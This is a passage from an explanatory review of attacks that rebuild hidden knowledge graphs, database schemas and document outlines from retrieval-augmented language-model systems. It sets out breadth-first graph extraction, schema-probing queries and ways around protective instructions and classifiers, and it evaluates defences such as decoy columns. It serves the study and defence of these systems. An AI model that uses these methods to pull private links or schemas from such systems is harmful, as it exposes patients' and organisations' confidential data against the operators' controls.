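Gu and colleagues use each answer to choose the next question. To recover a whole graph, they use breadth-first search, a standard method that visits every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. The software keeps a queue of nodes to ask about and a list of nodes it has already found. It asks about the first node in the queue, records the neighbours and links in the answer, and adds any new neighbours to the end of the queue.

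Suppose a clinical graph has six nodes and six links. Mrs Weber has atrial fibrillation, which doctors treat with warfarin. Mr Klein takes warfarin and has a thrombosis. Dr Roth treats both patients. An attacker starts out knowing only Mrs Weber's name.

| Question about | Neighbours in the answer | New nodes | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Weber | atrial fibrillation, Dr Roth | both | atrial fibrillation, Dr Roth |
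| Atrial fibrillation | Mrs Weber, warfarin | warfarin | Dr Roth, warfarin |
| Dr Roth | Mrs Weber, Mr Klein | Mr Klein | warfarin, Mr Klein |
| Warfarin | atrial fibrillation, Mr Klein | none | Mr Klein |
| Mr Klein | Dr Roth, warfarin, thrombosis | thrombosis | thrombosis |
| Thrombosis | Mr Klein | none | empty |

The attacker recovers the whole graph with five questions and uses a sixth to confirm that nothing is left. In the process, they learn about the illness of a man whose name they didn't know beforehand.

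The search can work despite some bad answers. If the answer about Dr Roth omits Mr Klein, the attacker still finds him by asking about warfarin, and the answer about Mr Klein then names Dr Roth. But the thrombosis is linked only to Mr Klein, so if the answer about him omits it, the attacker never learns of it.

To reach a particular node, Gu and colleagues instead use a depth-first search, which follows the most promising neighbour at each step. It needs fewer detours, but one invented link near the start can misdirect every later question. Breadth-first search did better at rebuilding whole graphs with the same number of questions.

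### Scoring a reconstruction

Gu and colleagues score a rebuilt graph in three ways. Node recovery is the share of the true nodes that the attacker found,

NRR = |V ∩ V̂| / |V|,

where V is the set of true nodes and V̂ is the set in the reconstruction. It takes no account of links. The largest common subgraph is the biggest piece that the two graphs share, links included, and its score is the number of nodes in that piece divided by the number in the true graph. Edit distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the reconstruction into the true graph, as a fraction of the highest possible count, so 0 is a perfect match.

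Suppose the attacker finds all six nodes in the example but links the thrombosis to Mrs Weber instead of Mr Klein. Node recovery is 1. The largest common subgraph excludes the misplaced thrombosis, so it has five of the six nodes and scores 0.83. Correcting the graph takes two edits, removing one link and adding another. If the maximum is 24 edits, for deleting all twelve nodes and links and inserting twelve new ones, the edit distance is 2/24, or 0.08.

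The researchers tested the search on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified critical-care records, and on Freebase, an open collection of facts about subjects such as people, films and places. They attacked LightRAG and ToG. In ToG, the model moves through the graph step by step. The ranges below cover the language models GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA3-8B.

| Data | System | Node recovery | Largest common subgraph | Edit distance |
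|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | LightRAG | 0.93–0.96 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.05–0.10 |
| MIMIC-IV | ToG | 0.91–0.92 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Freebase | LightRAG | 0.91–0.93 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Freebase | ToG | 0.89–0.91 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.10–0.11 |

These results are the basis for the paper's main claim of recovering over 90 per cent of a graph. The attack was less effective against Microsoft's GraphRAG, which gives the model summaries of whole regions of the graph. The attack recovered about 71 per cent of the nodes from GraphRAG's MIMIC-IV graphs.

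The middle column of scores needs some caution. In six of the twelve tests, the largest common subgraph contained a larger share of the true nodes than the attacker had recovered. That is impossible if the nodes have to match by name, so the measure probably compares only the shapes of the graphs. If so, the reconstruction that attributes somebody else's thrombosis to Mrs Weber would get a perfect score. Five of its nodes form a ring and the sixth connects to one of them, and the shape is the same whichever one it connects to.

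Language models learned many of Freebase's facts in pretraining, so a correct link in an answer may have come from the model's memory rather than from the store. Gu and colleagues point out that this overlap also leads models to add false links.

### Why large graphs come back incomplete

The same paper shows that the attack performs much worse on large graphs. On MIMIC-IV, node recovery fell from 0.92 for graphs of 100 to 500 nodes to 0.64 for those above 5,000, and the score for the largest common subgraph fell from 0.91 to 0.59. On Freebase, node recovery fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.91 to 0.63. The headline results for LightRAG roughly match or slightly exceed those for the smallest graphs, so they probably come mostly from small graphs too.

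All of these graphs were also pieces of larger ones. Gu and colleagues couldn't run the experiment on the full databases, so they cut MIMIC-IV into subgraphs around individual patients and took random connected pieces of Freebase. About 64 per cent of the MIMIC-IV pieces had no more than 1,000 nodes, and only 6.6 per cent had more than 5,000. Most of what the search comes across in a piece like this relates to one patient, whereas in a real hospital's graph, warfarin would link Mrs Weber to thousands of other people.

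Such heavily connected nodes are one reason for the decline. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software cuts off the description of a node's neighbours when it is too long. The attacker sees the omitted neighbours only if another route leads to them. Gu and colleagues tested this by varying the average number of links per node. Recovery was best at about five, where there were several routes to most nodes. At an average of 20, node recovery was 0.67 and the score for the largest common subgraph was 0.60.

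The search component is a second limit because it passes on only the highest-ranked items. In Liu and colleagues' targeted tests on patient conversations, Microsoft's GraphRAG fetched about 25 relations per request from a graph of 28,046. At that rate, an attacker would need more than 1,100 requests to see every relation, even if none came up twice. In practice, requests keep returning the same high-ranked relations and missing those just below the cut-off.

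Errors also compound as the search moves outward. If each answer in a chain has a 95 per cent chance of naming the right next node, a chain of ten answers is entirely correct only about 60 per cent of the time. Alternative routes correct some of these errors, but an invented node can lead to further questions about things that don't exist.

Part of the decline may come from asking too few questions, since the search stops after a set number of rounds. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this because it fixes the number of questions for each graph. Its software alternates between broad questions and questions about well-connected entities, returning to broad questions when recent answers contain mostly familiar material. A second model then removes entities and links that look invented. *Connect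 the Dots* (2026) describes a similar attack on ordinary text stores, which uses a graph of what the attacker has found so far to choose the next question.

The table shows the percentage of entities and of links that Yang and colleagues recovered. The systems had no instructions to keep the graph secret.

| Source of the graph | Entities | Questions | Questions per entity | Microsoft's GraphRAG: entities / links | LightRAG: entities / links |
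|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One novel | 466 | 400 | 0.86 | 81 / 78 | 94 / 93 |
| Short stories | 697 | 500 | 0.72 | 76 / 75 | 97 / 97 |
| Clinical guidelines | 1,415 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 87 / 80 | 96 / 96 |
| Farming texts | 1,705 | 1,000 | 0.59 | 85 / 84 | 88 / 87 |
| Twenty novels | 8,259 | 2,000 | 0.24 | 61 / 53 | 71 / 69 |

On the largest graph, the attacker had only one question for every four entities, and recovery was still rising with further questions. An attacker who asked more would presumably have recovered more, though the limits on context and search would remain. Even so, the attacker found about 5,000 entities with 2,000 questions. The search designed by Gu and colleagues takes about 110 questions per 100 nodes.

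Ordinary-looking questions recovered far less of the graphs. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the *Silent Leaks* attack, which explores a text store without suspicious instructions, and gave it 1,000 questions on the medical and farming graphs. It found 14 to 19 per cent of the entities and 2 to 8 per cent of the links. They had no access to the original code, so the original might do somewhat better. The attack was also designed to gather information from text rather than to recover a list of links.

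### Links around one known person

An attacker who wants to know about Mrs Weber doesn't need the whole graph. In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to recover only the direct links of 50 randomly chosen entities, each with at least five links, and allowed ten questions per entity. Under the operator's instructions, the model was not to repeat retrieved data or reveal entities, relations or how they connect.

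The table gives F1 scores in per cent. A link counted as correct only if both entities, the type of relation and its direction were right.

| Model writing the answers | 5,000 conversations | 5,000 emails | Over 50,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4 | 65.6 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 74.9 | 73.3 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 70.0 |

Older attacks scored close to zero on GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the instructions stopped these cruder attacks. A more capable model did not necessarily protect the graph better. GPT-5-mini leaked the graph more accurately than GPT-4o-mini, and Song and colleagues suggest that a model that carries out tasks more reliably also makes fewer mistakes when the task helps an attacker.

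Size mattered less here than it did for whole graphs, because the attacker had only one person's links to find, however many other people were in the graph. With ten times as many emails, the F1 score fell by 6 to 13 points. On GPT-4o-mini, asking only three questions per person gave an F1 of 63.2, compared with 65.6 for ten.

In the tests on GPT-4o-mini and the smaller set of emails, the new attack recovered 54 per cent of the 634 different links that the 50 entities had between them. Every attack that the researchers tried missed the same 191 links, or 30 per cent. Most of these were links that the search rarely fetched, such as minor connections of very well-connected people. The new attack recovered a higher average share per person, 66 per cent, which also suggests that it missed a larger share of the links around people who had many. The share missed by every attack might be smaller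 for a model that leaks more accurately, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

Accuracy fell quickly with distance from the starting person. The F1 score was 52.5 for links two steps away and 33.8 for links three steps away. The attack still recovered 23,916 correct links at three steps, because the number of links grows so fast with distance. An attacker also does not need a name to begin with. In one test, 29 exploratory questions produced 779 candidate names, of which 700 were real entities in the graph.

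In *Differentially Private GraphRAG*, a separate group (Fu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack by Song and colleagues and the depth-first search by Gu and colleagues on LightRAG and two other graph systems. They scored separately whether the attacker knew that two entities were linked and whether the attacker also knew the kind of link. With no defence in place, F1 was between 71 and 90 per cent for the existence of a link and between 62 and 86 per cent for its kind.

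Their test was easier in some ways. The attacker knew the names of all the entities beforehand, and a language model judged relations by their meaning rather than their exact wording. The documents came from two public question-answering collections based on Wikipedia, much of which the model had probably seen in training. Still, the results make it unlikely that the original findings depended on one group's software.

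### What links disclose that separate facts do not

The names of the six nodes in the small clinical graph reveal fairly little. Two people have some connection with a hospital, a doctor works there, and the hospital deals with atrial fibrillation, thrombosis and warfarin. The links reveal which patient has which illness. Someone who stole separate lists of patients, doctors and diagnoses would not learn this.

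Song and colleagues give similar examples from business. A company may not mind outsiders knowing the names of its employees and its computer services, but the links between them could show who owns a critical service and who can approve a sensitive action. A fraudster could use this information to decide whom to impersonate. In finance, a link might identify a firm's trading partners or the person who really owns the firm.

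An attacker can also combine links in ways the operator may not have expected. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep a rebuilt graph and search it. The attacker could find every patient of Dr Roth who takes warfarin, or two companies with the same hidden owner, without querying the original system again. An operator monitoring queries would see only the ones used to build the graph, and none of those need mention the fact the attacker eventually infers.

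An attacker can recover some links even when no answer contains them. *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where an owner deletes a sensitive relation before publishing a graph. The researchers used a version of Freebase with 14,541 entities and hid one type of relation for about 30 per cent of the entities that had it. The attacker could see the rest of the graph, including that relation for the other entities, and trained a classifier on features such as how many neighbours two entities share.

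The classifier's first guess was correct for 74 per cent of 563 films with hidden genres and 46 per cent of 112 entities with hidden award nominations. It got all three test cases wrong for a relation that occurred only 122 times in the graph, but three cases are too few to conclude much from. The genre result may be less impressive than it looks, because many films belong to a few common genres, and the researchers compared the attack with random guessing, not with always choosing the most common genre.

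Their attacker worked from a published graph, not from a chatbot's answers, but someone who has rebuilt most of a hidden graph could try the same method on links the search never fetched. Even if the hospital's graph contains no link from Mrs Weber to a drug trial, the attacker might infer that she is enrolled if her doctor, prescriptions and visit dates closely match those of patients already found to be in the trial.

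Such guesses would be less reliable on a rebuilt graph because many of its links may be false. On the clinical guidelines, 98 per cent of the links that Yang and colleagues recovered from LightRAG were real, but only 61 per cent of those from Microsoft's GraphRAG were. A rival who wants to copy the graph could hire experts to check it, but an insurer who finds a link from Mrs Weber to thrombosis can't easily check that link. Mrs Weber could then pay higher premiums because of Mr Klein's thrombosis.

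## Inferring database schemas and document outlines

A database schema is usually much smaller than a knowledge graph, and a system that turns questions into SQL has to repeat parts of the schema because each query must name real tables and columns.

Suppose the hospital lets its nurses ask for statistics and shows them each query. One nurse asks three questions.

| Question | Query that the nurse sees |
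|---|---|
| How many patients were born before 1950? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM patients WHERE birth_year < 1950` |
| How many visits were there in March? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM trial_visits WHERE visit_month = 3` |
| What was the average birth year at those visits? | `SELECT AVG(p.birth_year) FROM patients p JOIN trial_visits v ON p.patient_id = v.patient_id WHERE v.visit_month = 3` |

The answers are two counts and an average, which don't identify anyone. But the first two queries name two tables and a column in each, and the name `trial_visits` suggests the hospital is running a trial. The third query shows that both tables have a `patient_id` column and that matching values link a visit to a patient. The nurse now knows how to write a query listing everyone in the trial, though the database may reject it.

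### Rebuilding a schema from its queries

In a 2025 conference paper, Klisura and Rios automated this process. Their attacker starts with no knowledge of the database and sees only the system's output. The attacker sends 50 inputs, some of them random characters and others general questions about how the data are organised. A second model, from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, reads the output, drafts a schema and adds tables that such a database would be likely to contain. If the draft has a table of students, for example, the model might add courses and enrolments. The model then writes 30 more questions to fill the gaps and compiles a final schema from all the output. The attack costs a few cents per system.

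The researchers tested the attack on two public collections. Spider has 200 databases with about five tables each, and BIRD has 95 with about seven each. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, which are high only if the attacker finds most of the real names and adds few false ones. A column counted as correct only if the attacker put it in the right table.

| Model under attack | Type | Spider: tables / columns | BIRD: tables / columns |
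|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 97.3 / 85.7 | 94.2 / 35.2 |
| Llama 2 | General | 97.8 / 87.7 | 96.9 / 40.9 |
| Llama 3 | General | 85.2 / 74.1 | 76.5 / 29.4 |
| Code Llama | Fine-tuned for SQL | 99.4 / 96.1 | 98.3 / 49.7 |
| SQLCoder | Fine-tuned for SQL | 77.7 / 71.4 | 74.1 / 33.7 |
| T5-Large | Fine-tuned for SQL | 74.6 / 36.9 | 60.0 / 14.4 |
| GPT-4 with protective instructions | General | 77.2 / 51.5 | 68.0 / 23.4 |
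| Llama 2 with protective instructions | General | 90.4 / 82.2 | 91.1 / 35.6 |
| Llama 3 with protective instructions | General | 79.6 / 69.4 | 67.2 / 26.6 |

In their abstract, Klisura and Rios report top scores of 99 per cent for general models and 78 per cent for fine-tuned ones. But the 99 per cent score came from Code Llama, which they list elsewhere in the paper as fine-tuned. Fine-tuned models had both the highest and the lowest scores, so the results don't show that fine-tuning makes a schema safer.

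Columns were much harder to recover on BIRD than on Spider, probably because BIRD has more of them. In the subsets used in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026), Spider databases average about 22 columns and BIRD databases about 73. When the attacker started with 300 inputs instead of 50 against GPT-4, the column score rose from 35 to 60 per cent on BIRD and reached 100 per cent on Spider.

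In Klisura and Rios's results, the table score on Spider fell with 300 inputs, from 78 to 44 per cent for SQLCoder and from 75 to 36 per cent for T5-Large. This contradicts their claim that more inputs generally help against all the models. SQLCoder and T5-Large may invent table names when the input makes no sense, in which case more inputs would add more false names to the reconstruction.

The scores also exclude the keys because the researchers told the second model to omit them. Nobody has measured how often the attack would recover a link like the one through `patient_id`.

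Spider and BIRD are public, so some of the models may have been trained on these schemas. To rule this out, Klisura and Rios created 100 new databases, and the attack did just as well on them, with a table score of 99.8 per cent against GPT-4. However, GPT-4 had written the new schemas with human guidance, and the attack used a closely related model to guess the missing tables, which would tend to produce the kind of names GPT-4 chooses. A real hospital database with hundreds of tables and cryptic abbreviations would be a much harder test.

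The protection was a set of instructions telling the model to refuse nonsense, questions unrelated to the database and questions about the schema. When the attacker sent only random characters, these instructions cut the table score for GPT-4 on Spider from 65 per cent to 1 per cent. But the instructions can't block ordinary questions, because answering those is the system's purpose. With 100 starting inputs instead of 50, the attacker recovered almost every table name from the protected GPT-4, scoring 99.9 per cent on Spider and 98.5 per cent on BIRD.

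### What the names are worth to an intruder

Knowing the table names makes an SQL injection easier to target, but there is little evidence on how much it helps. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of knowing the schema in a different kind of attack, on teams of AI agents with access to a private table. On GPT-4.1, one theft succeeded for every 17 to 23 user requests when the attacker knew the schema, compared with 34 to 56 when the attacker did not. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 9 to 17 with the schema and 14 to 20 without it.

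Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the schema adds little protection. That seems fair for Gemini, but on GPT-4.1 hiding the schema made the attack two to three times slower. Their databases had only two tables, so an attacker without the schema had little to search through. Knowing the schema would probably matter more in a database with hundreds of tables.

An operator can't simply keep the schema from the model, because the model needs it to query the database well. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a system for querying an Oracle database scored 2.2 per cent with no schema and 62.6 per cent with an up-to-date one.

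*MaskSQL* (2025) describes a partial solution. Its software replaces sensitive names and values with abstract symbols before sending the question to a model on someone else's servers, then puts the real names back into the query that the model returns. On 300 complex BIRD questions, this method was more accurate than a small model that the owner could run privately. It hides the schema from the company that runs the large model, but a nurse who sees the finished query still sees the real names.

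### Giving each user part of the schema

Klisura and Rios recommend giving the model only the tables and columns that the current user is allowed to see. Most databases have permissions that control this access, often organised by role, so that a nurse and an accountant can read different columns. The database checks these permissions when it runs a query, which is too late to protect the schema.

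Fei and Yang give an example in which a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most per employee. The analyst is allowed to read the sales table but not the employees' departments. The model writes a query that joins the sales table to the employee table, and the database rejects it. The database returns no data, but an analyst who can see the rejected query learns that there is an employee table with columns for department and ID number.

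Fei and Yang also measured how well models follow such permissions when the prompt states them. They counted a violation whenever a model wrote a query it should have refused to write, or used a forbidden column. GPT-5's violation rate was 2.6 per cent on Spider, 10.5 per cent on BIRD and 17.8 per cent on LiveSQLBench, a harder collection. Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model specialised in SQL, had a violation rate of 65 per cent on BIRD. It should have refused about 65 per cent of the BIRD requests, so it was more or less ignoring the permissions.

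They then removed the forbidden columns from the prompt, as Klisura and Rios recommend, but the models still guessed some of the missing names. On about 1,500 BIRD questions, the number of queries from a DeepSeek model that used real but forbidden columns fell from 495 to 245. For GPT-5-mini it rose from 69 to 144, and the overall violation rate rose from 12.7 to 26.8 per cent.

The remedy keeps the schema secret better than these results suggest. Most of GPT-5-mini's violations were answers to questions it should have refused, but they used only permitted columns and so revealed no hidden names. Some of the correct guesses may also have come from training, since BIRD is public. A user cannot rely on a guess unless something confirms it. The database might confirm it by reporting "permission denied" for a hidden column and "no such column" for an invented one, so the system should show users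 the same message in both cases.

Training a model to refuse forbidden requests also makes it much worse at answering permitted ones. Fei and Yang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on examples from Spider and tested it on BIRD. The share of forbidden requests it correctly refused rose from 15 to 87 per cent, but its accuracy on permitted questions fell from 45 to 32 per cent. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found the same trade-off, although adding a separate verification step made refusals more precise.

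*SAFENLIDB* (2025) distinguishes defences that act before the model writes its query from later checks. For schemas, a later check could be quite simple. To label their test questions, Fei and Yang used a program that lists every table and column in a query. An operator could run the same kind of program on each new query and withhold any that contains a name the user isn't allowed to see, without relying on the model's judgement.

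### Can a table of contents give away the text?

A document's outline, like a database schema, describes the contents without including them. Retrieval systems sometimes give a model the whole table of contents for orientation but only a few passages of the text. In a 2026 paper on the research repository Zenodo and a HackerNoon article the same year, Yurii Chudinov argued that a model can use the headings to reconstruct the missing text.

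Chudinov tested this on an unpublished technical specification of about 700 pages. The models received its table of contents and two chapters, then answered 20 questions, nearly all about other chapters. The article reports 340 runs on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though it names only five in its results and mentions eight or ten elsewhere.

The table shows the clearest result, which is how many of the 20 questions each Claude model declined to answer because the information was missing.

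| Model | Outline of the supplied chapters only | Full outline |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 19 | 9 |
| Sonnet | 18 | 6 |
| Opus | 18 | 0 |

The full outline evidently made the models much more willing to answer. When Chudinov removed the extra headings and summaries, citations of sections that the models had not received also fell from 111 to 15, but this drop is less informative because a model can hardly cite a section number it has never seen.

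The article says that a table of contents is enough to reconstruct a document, but the "0% grounded accuracy" it reports for questions about the missing chapters can't show whether the models reconstructed anything. A claim counted as grounded if someone could verify it from the text the model had received. An answer about a missing chapter would almost always fail that test, even if it matched the real chapter word for word. The other scoring categories were plausible fabrications, wrong fabrications and honest refusals, so there was no category for a correct guess about unseen text.

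The examples in the article suggest that the models mostly invented their answers. The specification leaves open which bytes stand for true and false, but the models answered 1 and 0, as in many programming languages. Models from all three companies also made the same mistakes about four other topics, including how to store whole numbers. In each case, the models described common practice where the specification departs from it.

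The models may well have guessed the conventional parts of the specification correctly, but a competent engineer could do that without seeing the outline. The models got the unconventional parts wrong, and those would interest a rival most. Chudinov also projects that feeding the answers back into other models would expand about 60 invented terms to about 125. This would lengthen the false specification, but there is no reason to think it would make it more accurate.

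### What a better test would need

A convincing test would use many unpublished documents by different authors, because even thousands of runs on one specification show only what happens with that specification. Each model would answer the same questions under at least three conditions: with the real outline, with a one-sentence description of the subject, and with an outline from a different document in the same field. People would then compare each answer with the real text without knowing which condition it came from.

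The important result is the difference between conditions. If 30 per cent of claims were correct with the outline and 28 per cent with only the one-sentence description, the headings would have added almost nothing. The scorers should also count unusual details separately, since correct guesses about standard practice could otherwise hide a failure to infer any of the details worth protecting.

Researchers in other fields have also had trouble deciding what counts as a reconstruction. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025), which focuses on image models, found no consensus on how to define one or measure success.

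The evidence is much stronger for schemas than for document outlines. Klisura and Rios tested nearly 400 databases and compared each reconstruction with the true schema, so wrong guesses lowered the score. The model could also leak table and column names directly, because they were in its input. The missing chapters of Chudinov's specification were not in the input. The document was unpublished, so the chapters were presumably not in the training data either, and the models could leak only the headings.

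### Treating metadata as confidential

Chudinov's main remedy is never to show the model headings for text it doesn't have. The simplest version removes those headings from the outline, but he hasn't tested it as a product feature. He did test a system that starts with no outline and lets the model fetch whole sections through an index. Haiku, the weakest Claude model, then answered every question correctly. Fetching whole sections solves the problem of invented answers, but it also gives the user the real text, so a confidential document would still need a permission check on every section. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied text did not work with Opus.

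He also proposes treating metadata (data that describe other data) as confidential whenever the source is confidential. He argues that a model could reconstruct the source from its metadata, but his experiment doesn't establish this. A better reason is that a heading or table name can itself be secret. For example, a section title such as "Deaths in the high-dose group" reveals information even if the rest of the report stays hidden.

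Applying the rule to everything would hide many harmless headings and make it harder for staff to request documents they didn't know existed. A more practical version would give headings, file names and column names the same access restrictions as the content by default, and let the owner release the harmless ones. Klisura and Rios recommend essentially this for databases. This default would hide the trial table's existence from a patient's assistant, while the researchers who run the trial could still query the table.

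## Defending a knowledge graph against reconstruction

An operator can hide a schema from users without changing the answers they get. A knowledge graph is harder to hide, because a useful answer about Mrs Weber's treatment has to reveal some of the links around her. A defence has to allow such answers while stopping users from collecting the links systematically.

Song and colleagues ran most of the available trials, using their own attack, which targets the links around one known entity. They tested it on Microsoft's GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini and the 5,000 Enron emails, again allowing up to ten questions about each of 50 entities. The table groups the results, in per cent, by the stage at which each defence acts.

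| Stage | Defence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 63.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Before the search | Trained classifier | 47.4 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| Before the search | Language model judging intent | 52.9 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| Before the search | OpenAI's moderation service | 62.2 | 68.5 | 65.2 |
| Before the search | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 53.1 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| Search results | Similarity filter | 45.9 | 40.3 | 42.9 |
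| Search results | Masking of personal data | 41.3 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| Table shown to the model | Identical row identifiers | 43.4 | 51.3 | 47.0 |
| Table shown to the model | Decoy columns | 10.1 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Table shown to the model | Both | 12.7 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Writing the answer | Instruction not to disclose data | 64.9 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| Writing the answer | Instruction to paraphrase | 62.6 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
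| Writing the answer | Instruction to quote only relevant parts | 65.1 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| Writing the answer | Instruction to refuse extraction attempts | 61.9 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Across questions | Rate and repetition limits | 63.9 | 66.5 | 65.2 |

### Screening the questions

The trained classifier did badly because the attacks in its training data were unlike the new one. Song and colleagues trained it on ordinary questions and on four older attacks in which the attacker openly asks the model to repeat its data. It separated ordinary questions from attacks perfectly in validation, but it blocked only 26 per cent of the new attack's questions, which look like requests for routine data processing. A language model that judged the intent of each question blocked 19 per cent. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks for harmful content in general, blocked none.

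After the researchers gave Amazon's service examples of what to refuse, it blocked 61 per cent of the questions, but the attack still reached an F1 of 47.1. About four questions in ten got through, and the attack does almost as well with three questions per entity as with ten. The researchers had also removed some wording that would have triggered the service's filter, so the F1 score describes an attacker who had adapted to this defence, as a real one probably would.

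These block rates count only the attacker's questions. The researchers do not report how many ordinary questions each screen would block, and blocking those could be a serious problem in a hospital. A ward pharmacist has a good reason to ask which of Dr Roth's patients take warfarin, but someone copying the graph could ask the same question.

### Filtering the search results

The similarity filter drops any retrieved record that is not close enough in meaning to the question. This removes the loosely related links that an attacker would otherwise collect, but the filter can't distinguish an attacker's question about Mrs Weber from her doctor's, because both are equally close in meaning to her records.

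A stricter filter soon makes the system much less useful. When Liu and colleagues raised the similarity threshold step by step on their store of patient conversations, leakage fell, but so did the quality of the answers, judged against those of real doctors. At a threshold of 0.8, the search returned almost nothing for most questions, so the model answered from its general knowledge. Song and colleagues set their filters to reduce answer quality by less than 7 per cent, but more than 40 per cent of the links the attacker claimed were still correct.

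Masking replaces personal names, email addresses, usernames and account names with labels before the text reaches the model. The links that survived presumably joined companies, projects and other things that are not personal data, or contained names the filter had missed. Masking suits an assistant that answers questions about a company's projects much better than it suits a clinical assistant, because a doctor who asks about Mrs Weber needs the system to find her by name.

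### Instructions, noise and shorter answers

Telling the model to keep the graph secret stopped the older attacks but did almost nothing against the new one. Even with an instruction to refuse any extraction attempt, the new attack reached an F1 of 60.1, and 70.9 on Alibaba's Qwen3 30B. Gu and colleagues also found protective instructions fragile. They suggest that an instruction loses influence when a long stretch of retrieved text follows it.

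Summarising retrieved material can increase leakage. Liu and colleagues had a model write a summary before a second step wrote the answer. This reduced leakage when the attacker's questions were unrelated to the data. When the attacker asked about a particular disease, the summary kept whatever concerned that disease, and the share of entities and relations that leaked could rise.

Privacy-Aware Decoding, another defence that Song and colleagues tested, adds random noise to the scores from which the model picks each token. It needs access to those scores, so they could test it only on Qwen3. Without a defence, the attack had an F1 of 75.4 and ordinary answers scored 26.9 for quality. Moderate noise lowered these figures to 70.0 and 23.2. The largest amount lowered them to 53.2 and 3.3, making the answers nearly worthless while the attack still recovered a good part of the graph.

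The method adds noise mainly where the model seems unsure, on the theory that a model is less confident when it leaks private data. Qwen3 was about as confident when it copied links for the attacker as when it answered ordinary questions, so the method could not target the noise at the leaks.

Capping the length of answers works better against copying a whole graph. When Gu and colleagues cut the limit from 200 to 100 tokens, their breadth-first search recovered noticeably less, especially from large graphs with well-connected nodes. At 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, an answer can list perhaps ten links, so the attacker has to ask several times about a drug that hundreds of patients take. The cap helped less on small graphs, because a short answer can list all of a node's neighbours. It also cuts short the answers honest users get, and an attacker can ask the model to continue.

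### Changing the table that the model reads

The two most effective defences in the trials by Song and colleagues alter the table of links that the software gives the model. Both exploit how the model reads this table when it follows the attacker's instructions.

Models tend to mix up rows. If one row links Mrs Weber to atrial fibrillation and another links Mr Klein to thrombosis, a model may report that Mrs Weber has a thrombosis. The attack reduces these mistakes by making the model tie every link to a row identifier. Without identifiers, the attack's precision fell from 64.9 to 34.4 per cent. The first defence, ID Alignment, therefore gives every row the same identifier. Ordinary questions don't depend on the identifiers, so the change should have little effect on the answers.

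The second defence, Decoy, adds two columns of false endpoints to the table. For the hospital, two rows might look like this.

| Row | Decoy source | Decoy destination | Real source | Real destination | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr Klein | atrial fibrillation | Mrs Weber | atrial fibrillation | diagnosed with |
| 1 | Mrs Weber | thrombosis | Mr Klein | thrombosis | diagnosed with |

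In a real table, the columns do not have these labels. The decoys have the more obvious names, and the operator instructs the model never to use them in an answer. The model should follow that instruction when a doctor asks a normal question. An attacker tends to override earlier instructions and asks for the entities in each row, which makes the model more likely to use the decoys.

On GPT-4o-mini, decoys alone brought the F1 down to 14.5. Adding identical identifiers raised it to 16.8, and also adding the instruction to refuse raised it to 17.9, so the extra measures did not help. They did help on Qwen3, where the F1 was 27.4 with decoys alone, 15.5 with decoys and identical identifiers, and 14.8 with all three measures.

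The F1 on Qwen3 is low because the defence mixed the true links with many false ones. With all three measures in place, the attacker still recovered 51.5 per cent of the true links, but only 8.6 per cent of the links in its reconstruction were true. The 50 entities had about 13 links each, so a typical reconstruction for one entity would contain six or seven true links among roughly 75 claimed links.

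Such a list would be nearly worthless to a rival who wants to copy the graph. But someone who already suspects that Mrs Weber takes warfarin learns something from seeing that link among 75 claims, because she could in principle be linked to any of thousands of entities. An attacker could also repeat the query and look for links that keep coming back, unless the operator keeps the decoys the same each time. Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the decoys and adapted to them.

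Decoys can also harm the people in the data. Accidental errors in a reconstruction carry the same risk, but with a decoy, the operator has deliberately made a false statement about a real patient.

### How much honest users lose

Song and colleagues conclude that their two changes leave ordinary answers largely intact. Their quality score, Rouge-L, was 28.7 without a defence and between 27.4 and 27.7 with the changes. Rouge-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both an answer and a reference answer, so it measures wording rather than whether the answer is right.

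Suppose a doctor asks who takes warfarin for a thrombosis, and the reference answer is "Mr Klein takes warfarin for a thrombosis". The reply "Mrs Weber takes warfarin for a thrombosis" scores 71 because five of its seven words match, while the reply "Mr Klein" scores 44. The dangerous answer scores higher than the correct one, and both scores are well above the undefended system's average of 28.7.

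The choice of questions also favoured the defences. GPT-5-mini wrote the 200 test questions, two from each of 100 emails. The system gives the model passages of source text along with the table, so it could probably answer many of these questions from the passages alone. Decoys would be most likely to cause wrong answers to questions that require several links from different documents, which are the main reason to use graph RAG.

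Fu and colleagues used questions of that kind, from the Wikipedia-based collections HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and compared short answers with the correct ones. Decoys lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points across six combinations of system and collection, and identical identifiers lowered them by at most 3.3. This is better evidence that the changes do little harm to answers, although the same tests showed that they also gave little protection.

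### The same defences on other systems

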